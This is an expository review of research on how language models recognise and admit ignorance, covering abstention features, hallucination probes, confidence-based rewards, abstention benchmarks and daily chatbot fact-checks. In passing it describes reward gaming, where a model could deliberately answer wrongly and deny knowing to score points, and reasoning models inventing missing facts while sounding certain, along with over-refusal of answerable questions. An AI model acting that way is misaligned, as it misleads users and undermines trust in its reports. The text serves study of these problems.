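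Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such patterns, or features, control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer a question. By default, a question activates features that lead Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default, and Claude then answers. For example, Claude says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

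The researchers tested this account by switching on the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude then replied quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference, because the "known" features respond to the name rather than to the requested fact. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

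This may be why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many research papers. It would also fit Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain more often on made-up works of art than on obscure real ones.

The account is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some interventions also had unexpected results. For example, switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

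### Raising and lowering confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested more systematically whether confidence affects abstention. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o twice. The first time, GPT-4o had to pick an answer. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to that answer, rescaled to match how often it was right on a separate set of questions. The second time, it could also abstain by choosing a fifth option.

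GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, when it couldn't abstain, predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, or its topic and wording. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

But it did not use this confidence well. When it had to answer every question, it was right 63.7% of the time, and when it could abstain, 69.1% of the answers it gave were right. On the questions used for rescaling, its confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. If that also held for the test questions, then among all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher confidence in at most 10%. In that case, at least 81% of its answers would have been right if it had answered only the 43.4% of questions where its confidence was highest.

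These results only establish a correlation. For a causal test, the researchers needed a model whose hidden states they could change, and used Google's Gemma 3 27B:

1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and compared the probability it gave to its answer with the probability it gave to abstaining. They chose 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one.
2. They subtracted the average hidden state for the small-gap questions from the average for the large-gap questions.
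3. While Gemma processed 500 other questions, they added this difference to its hidden states to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. The change was at most about 6% of the hidden state's usual size.

Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions when the researchers did not intervene, on 66.5% when they pushed it most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it most strongly towards high confidence.

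It is less clear whether the researchers changed confidence itself. The gap in step 1 depends partly on the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so this is mostly another way of describing the change in its choices.

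The experiment is still good evidence that an internal state affects whether Gemma answers, but that state contained little information about whether Gemma was right. From the most cautious extreme of the push to the least, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the push didn't change its other answers, the additional ones were right about half the time, not much less often than its most cautious answers. A probe on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.59 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

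Kumaran and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemma and two other models to state their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for the confidence derived from probabilities, although it was less accurate at predicting which answers were right. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results may not hold for models that rarely abstain.

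### Recall and truth

A state that affects whether a model abstains may still not track whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because many texts mention the two together, although he was born in Honolulu. It reaches this answer in much the same way as it would reach a true one about him.

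The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They attributed an error to a strong association with the name if the change was larger than the average for right answers. By this measure, 1,406 errors came from a strong association and the other 7,381 did not.

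They then tested how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The areas under the ROC curve were:

| Signal | Errors without a strong association | Errors from a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the attention paid to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
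| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals detected errors well when the model had little information, and much less well when it had learned a misleading association. Page views, which don't depend on the model, detected errors from lack of information almost as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes detected may therefore have been how well known the subject is.

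Errors from strong associations are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of the model's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers sorted the errors, since they defined the two kinds by how much the model relied on the name. But they did not use the hidden states to sort the errors, and the hidden states for right answers also overlapped with those for errors from strong associations. The best probe still had an area under the curve of 0.69 on these errors, so the hidden states contained some information about truth, but too little to rely on.

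Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse questions it had answered wrongly without being misled by a strong association. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those where a strong association misled it, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it on errors that came from strong associations, its refusal rate on such questions rose only to 33%.

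One possible reply is that hidden states contain more than one signal of truth. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, usually about popular subjects, the signal depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks the knowledge, the signal depends more on patterns in the answer it has produced. A probe can predict from hidden states which of the two is operating, which could help a detector choose which signal to read. But knowing that a model has stored information about a subject doesn't show that the information is true.

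Another reply is that the right answer may be present inside the model even when it gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared the score of the right answer's first token in the middle layers of small open models with the scores of the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions. In a substantial share of failures, the right token scored highest of these, but the model still produced a different word. For most of the models, raising the support for the right token to the level typical of correct answers made it the top prediction in most failures, though most of the full answers were still wrong.

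This doesn't give the model a way to detect its mistake, because the researchers already knew which token to look for. Someone who gives the wrong name may recognise the right one when a friend says it, but until then, having the right name in memory doesn't show them that their answer was wrong.

### Shortcuts that fail on new material

A probe can also succeed by reading features of the question that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several such shortcuts. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict its accuracy by recognising the subject. If some questions offer two options, a guess is right half the time, so the probe can predict success on those. Faulty answer keys create a third shortcut. If the key lists only physics as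 Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and the probe can learn to predict failure on similar questions.

Seo and colleagues estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract this from its actual performance. They find that existing methods depend heavily on shortcuts, which stop working on questions from other sources. The subtraction may remove too much, since it attributes to the question any performance that the question and the model's state could each explain.

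Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that models describing images more often mention objects that aren't in the picture towards the end of a description. A simple shortcut for detecting these errors, which looks only at how late a word comes, had an average area under the curve of 0.80 across six models. Five methods that read the models' internal signals had averages of 0.73 to 0.81.

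The researchers tested whether the methods relied on position by deleting the sentences before a word or replacing them with uninformative text. For the two methods based on attention, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in score. Methods that depended on position dropped to performing near chance when a prompt made hallucinations occur earlier.

Ahdritz and colleagues' probe lost some accuracy when they moved it from Wikipedia to code, but it still worked, perhaps because they had first removed the obvious shortcuts. A probe that works on new topics may still miss new kinds of error. For example, one that detects unfamiliar names in both history and sport would still miss a falsehood that the model had learned well in either subject.

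### Whether another model can predict as well

If a model's hidden states contain private information about what it can answer, the model should predict its own success better than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, to make the same predictions about Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

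These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted Llama would be right would have done about as well as either model. When the researchers also showed the two models the answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

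*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such comparisons can hide private information. The models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe on one model's hidden states could therefore predict the other's success by detecting whether its own model knew the answer. Similarly, two students who learned from the same textbook can each predict the other's results fairly well by asking whether they know the answer themselves.

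The researchers trained probes on all the questions and then tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states now did slightly better than probes on another model's. The advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers on, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. On mathematics problems there was no advantage, and in one of the two sets other models' states were often better predictors.

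Even the advantage on factual questions is small. In a comparison that included a larger outside model, Gemma-2-9B's own probe scored 0.034 higher than the best outside probe on trivia questions, averaged over layers. That is 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score, which implies an area under the curve of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the outside probe, both close to chance.

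The test may also be biased against the outside probe. On the selected questions, a sign that the other model can answer means that the target model can't, whereas in training the same sign usually meant that the target model could. The mathematical questions had the same bias but didn't produce an advantage, so the bias probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Related experiments ask whether models can predict what they will do, which is a different matter from whether they will be right. Their results conflict:

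- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on the same kind of data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction.
- *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that models predict themselves better than other models can, along with the objection that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves. Since nothing is more similar to a model than itself, an advantage of this kind doesn't require it to observe its own processing.

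Of the three claims about internal states, the best supported is that they affect whether a model abstains, at least in models that researchers have altered. Internal states also vary with whether a model can answer, but mainly when its errors come from a lack of knowledge, and much less when it has learned a falsehood. There is only weak evidence, so far limited to factual questions, that they contain information about the model's knowledge that another model could not work out.

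An outside predictor may be enough for a developer who only wants to know when a model is likely to be wrong. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the checked answers of eight models. It predicted each model's success better than a predictor trained only on that model's answers, with average gains of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in area under the curve. It still ranked answers well on a new set of questions, but its confidence had to be adjusted using a small sample of checked answers.

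*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. When models read a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they went on to do. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's.

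## Training and testing models to admit ignorance

A second model can flag doubtful answers, but a chatbot would be easier to rely on if it abstained on its own. Developers can train it to do so if they have some ground truth about when it should have abstained.

### What the training requires

The simplest method is to ask a model many questions, mark its answers against a key, and fine-tune the model to predict the marks. Kapoor and colleagues did this in 2024, and Kirichenko and colleagues cite their work as evidence that fine-tuning can improve the confidence a model states. But the marks apply only to that model as it was when it was tested. If the developer later teaches it new facts, it may be able to answer questions it used to get wrong, so the developer has to ask all the questions again.

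In reinforcement learning, a program marks the model's new answers throughout training, so the marks reflect the current model. To encourage abstention, the developer can penalise wrong answers but not "I don't know", so that the model scores highest by following Chow's rule. An answer key is enough for questions that have answers, but somebody has to establish that the others are unanswerable. Researchers often make unanswerable questions by deleting information from a sound problem. If the problem can still be solved without that information, the key wrongly lists abstention as the correct response.

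Training can also act on a model's word probabilities instead of its statements. In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) narrowed the spread of these probabilities when an answer was right and widened it when the answer was wrong. They trained the model on three sets of questions and tested it on those and eight others, where it was more accurate overall than models trained by rival methods. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so this result alone doesn't show that the model got better at admitting ignorance. However, they also report gains on tests of self-knowledge.

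### A reward for accurate confidence

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, regardless of the confidence stated with it. Training on this score therefore provides no incentive to state 60% confidence instead of 100%.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model answer a question, reflect on its answer and state a confidence *c*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

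*y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

which is correctness minus the Brier score for that answer. On average this comes to

*p* − [*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²] = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The model therefore earns the most on average, *p*², by stating a confidence of *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27, and stating 100% earns 0.20.

Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer it considers most likely to be right. Rewarding only accurate confidence would not ensure this, because the model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0% and lose nothing. The two parts of the reward must also be balanced. If the developer counted the squared error twice, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the model would do better to give the absurd answer, which earns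 0.

If abstaining earns nothing, it is never the best response under this reward, because even a guess at Adam Kalai's birthday, made with 0.3% confidence, has an expected reward slightly above zero. The developer therefore has to add a rule that withholds answers below a confidence threshold, and can choose different thresholds for a pharmacy and a pub quiz.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, object that the extra reflection takes time and often ends in a warning the user can't act on. The objection is fair for a chatbot that only displays its confidence score, but a program could also search for the answer when the score is low.

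### Asking a model whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models to say whether they know an answer. They put each trivia question to a model and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so that it could not simply defend what it had just said. The two replies together earned these points:

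| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers correctly** | 2 | 1 |
| **Answers wrongly** | 0 | 1 |

Under this scoring, a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. If points had depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could have earned all of them by answering every question wrongly on purpose and always denying that it knew. Saying "I know" earns 2*p* points on average, where *p* is the chance that the answer is right, and saying "I don't" earns 1, so the model should claim knowledge when *p* is above 50%. An error penalty of 1 gives the same threshold, which is too low for many medical or legal questions.

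Ordinary reinforcement learning is awkward to use when a reward depends on two separate conversations. Park and colleagues instead made copies of the model with small random changes to their parameters, scored each copy, shifted the model towards the copies that scored well, and repeated.

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 71% and 31%. Park and colleagues summarise such pairs of figures as

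*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers it claimed to know) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers it claimed to know),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A model whose claims are unrelated to its success scores 0, and a score of 1 is moderate. Qwen2.5 3B went from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 and 0.95 of two much more accurate models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.68. It answered 93% of the questions correctly but also claimed to know 88% of the answers it got wrong. All of these models are now old.

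To test whether the models had learned more than a particular wording, Park and colleagues asked the questions again with an instruction, never used in training, to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. Their measure of agreement between abstention and correctness rose from 60% to 78% for the 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 60% to 67% for the 7-billion-parameter model. It is hard to read off the exact share of questions on which the smaller model either answered correctly or abstained where it had previously been wrong.

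They also tried made-up facts, where recognizing a name doesn't help. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it to report its knowledge using only real trivia. Its *d*′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that it was drawing on what it had learned. But its reports of whether it knew the answer matched whether it answered correctly on only 49.0% of the questions, down from 53.9%. It answered 51.1% correctly, so it would have done about as well by always saying it didn't know. Unless these figures average several runs, they imply that it almost always said this, and that the higher *d*′ depends on very few claims to know.

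### Comparing two solutions

A reward for the right final answer also rewards a lucky shortcut. Li and colleagues tried to teach models to tell sound reasoning from unsound before the usual training in mathematics:

1. Three models of different sizes solved 8,556 mathematics problems several times each.
2. The researchers paired solutions to the same problem, including pairs in which a small model was right and a larger one wrong.
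3. A much larger model judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the verdicts on which at least five of the eight agreed.
4. They fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 of these comparisons, and then trained it on mathematics as usual.

The ground truth comes partly from an answer key and partly from the larger model's judgements. Repeating each judgement removes verdicts that vary, but not mistakes that the larger model makes every time.

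Li and colleagues tested the models on AbstentionBench, without telling them that they could abstain. The results for a 14-billion-parameter model were:

| | Mathematics problems solved | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | Abstentions that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 67.2% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| Comparisons first | 69.4% | 51.8% | 92.5% |

The comparisons improved abstention without making the model worse at mathematics, but the model still tried to answer nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The advantage also depended on model size, since for models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning on about 80,000 solved problems led to slightly better abstention than the comparisons did.

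The training used only mathematics, so AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects, already tests whether the gain carries over. Li and colleagues also gave the 4-billion-parameter model 458 questions with retrieved documents, some of which contradicted each other. It handled 55.1% correctly, compared with 51.4% after the usual training and 54.7% after reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention directly. The gain that carried over was mostly in choosing between sources, and much less in willingness to abstain. When the documents supported no agreed answer, this model abstained 35.1% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the model rewarded for abstaining and 42.1% for the original model with no extra training.

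### Refusing questions it could answer

A model can abstain on every unanswerable question by abstaining on everything. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they fine-tuned a model on about 23,000 unanswerable problems and 57,000 answerable ones. The fine-tuned model scored higher than their own method on F1, which combines the last two columns of the table above. But at 14 billion parameters, it got only 76.7% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for the model trained on comparisons. When the prompt invited abstention, these scores fell to 68.1% and 84.0%.

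That is a bad tradeoff for someone whose questions mostly have answers. An instruction increased abstention with a smaller loss of accuracy. When told it could abstain, the model trained on comparisons declined 62.5% of unanswerable questions, up from 51.8%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

Another way to detect excessive refusal is to make a model answer the questions it has declined. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose by only about six percentage points. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the declined questions right, so nearly all of its abstentions were justified. A model that got half of its declined questions right would be withholding too many correct answers, unless errors were very harmful.

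### Whether longer reasoning helps

Training a model to reason step by step can make it less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 sources. They compared two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the versions that had not had this training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. They often wrote that they were uncertain, then invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them better at solving problems but generally worse at abstaining.

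These models date from early 2025 or before. The scoring relied on a small language model to identify abstentions, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked.

Li and colleagues' later experiments suggest that the harm varies greatly between models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, F1 fell by 14.9 points in a model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 1.2 to 2.6 points in three models with 4 billion to 14 billion. When the models had first learned to compare solutions, F1 fell by 4.9 points in the smallest model and by at most 0.5 in the others. So rewarding right answers can weaken abstention, but a developer can prevent most of the damage.

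Models may have less trouble detecting a faulty question than responding to it appropriately. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to indicate in their answers when it can't.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, stop a model when its reasoning expresses doubt too often. They compiled 102 phrases typical of reasoning about faulty problems, such as "impossible to determine". A program counts these phrases as the model reasons and stops it when they become too frequent. To set the limit, one of their methods records the highest frequency the phrases reach on each of a set of sound problems, then applies conformal prediction to those values. The developer can then keep the chance of stopping the model on a new sound problem, exchangeable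 with those in the set, to, say, 5%. Setting the limit this way requires no examples of faulty problems.

In tests on 12 reasoning models, the method saved computation on faulty questions and made the models more reliable, especially in mathematics. It can't help when a model invents a missing fact without expressing doubt.

### The state of the leading models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1.

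The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it can't give the right answer, not how often a user will see a wrong answer. A model that knows 98 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly at the other two has a rate of 100%, though only 2% of its answers are wrong. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier version of the results, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but was far from the top for accuracy.

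This is how a model can lead on accuracy and do badly on hallucination. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how each model's responses divide:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
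| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.1 scores 9 points higher with no penalty, but with a penalty of 3 it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Claude Opus 5.5 came second on net score with 48, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

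Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Grok 4 was the most accurate, but Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated least. Anthropic's later models gained mostly by knowing more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached a net score of 40 with a hallucination rate of 55%. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%, 14 points above its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The current version of the benchmark, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with these.

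Extra reasoning made little difference on the earlier version, where GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next setting up.

The scoring may also affect what developers aim for. Unlike most prominent tests in 2025, Artificial Analysis' overall index now gives some credit for abstaining. It combines nine tests, and according to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. If the index simply adds up the weighted percentages, one more right answer raises the score by 0.1 points, while a wrong one raises the hallucination rate to 1 in 40 and lowers the score by 0.125. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the guess has a better than about 56% chance of being right. That is a real incentive to abstain, though 85%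 of the index depends on other things.

AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts. It doesn't test whether a model notices a false premise or asks for missing information. A model that can search the web may also behave quite differently. The test doesn't show how often Gemini 4 Carbon abstained on questions it could have answered. Memorised questions don't seem to be a problem, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

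### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, whereas most tests use each question once, with a fixed answer key. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says that staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, consistency, use of current information, openness about sources and uncertainty, and balance on civic questions. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But several chatbots gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented old information as current.

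TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several of them correctly gave the women's European Championship of 2025 on some days and wrongly gave 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek said Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

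Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August, subtracted the 2,316 in July, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August, so a source for the two original numbers would not have supported the answer.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that true, outdated and false answers all came in the same confident tone. Someone who asked the football question every day would notice the answer changing and might start to doubt it, but most people ask once. Twenty-two questions, mostly about British public life, are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general.

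Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues measured consistency on a larger set. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that they asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. In mid-2025, running on GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT was right 80% of the time, which is the accuracy a user who asked once could expect, but it was right all ten times on only 72.9% of the hypotheses. The lower figure matters more to a company that needs the same question answered correctly every time.

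If each of ChatGPT's attempts had independently had an 80% chance of being right, it would have got only about 11% of the hypotheses right all ten times. Its successes and failures were therefore mostly consistent across attempts. On the hypotheses it didn't get right every time, it was right only about 26% of the time, so it must have repeated many of its errors.

Even ten right answers in a row could be poor evidence of knowledge. ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses because it tended to answer yes. A program that always answered yes would be perfectly consistent, and would be right ten times out of ten on every supported hypothesis. The test also required a yes or no answer, so it could not show whether ChatGPT would have abstained on the hypotheses it kept getting wrong.
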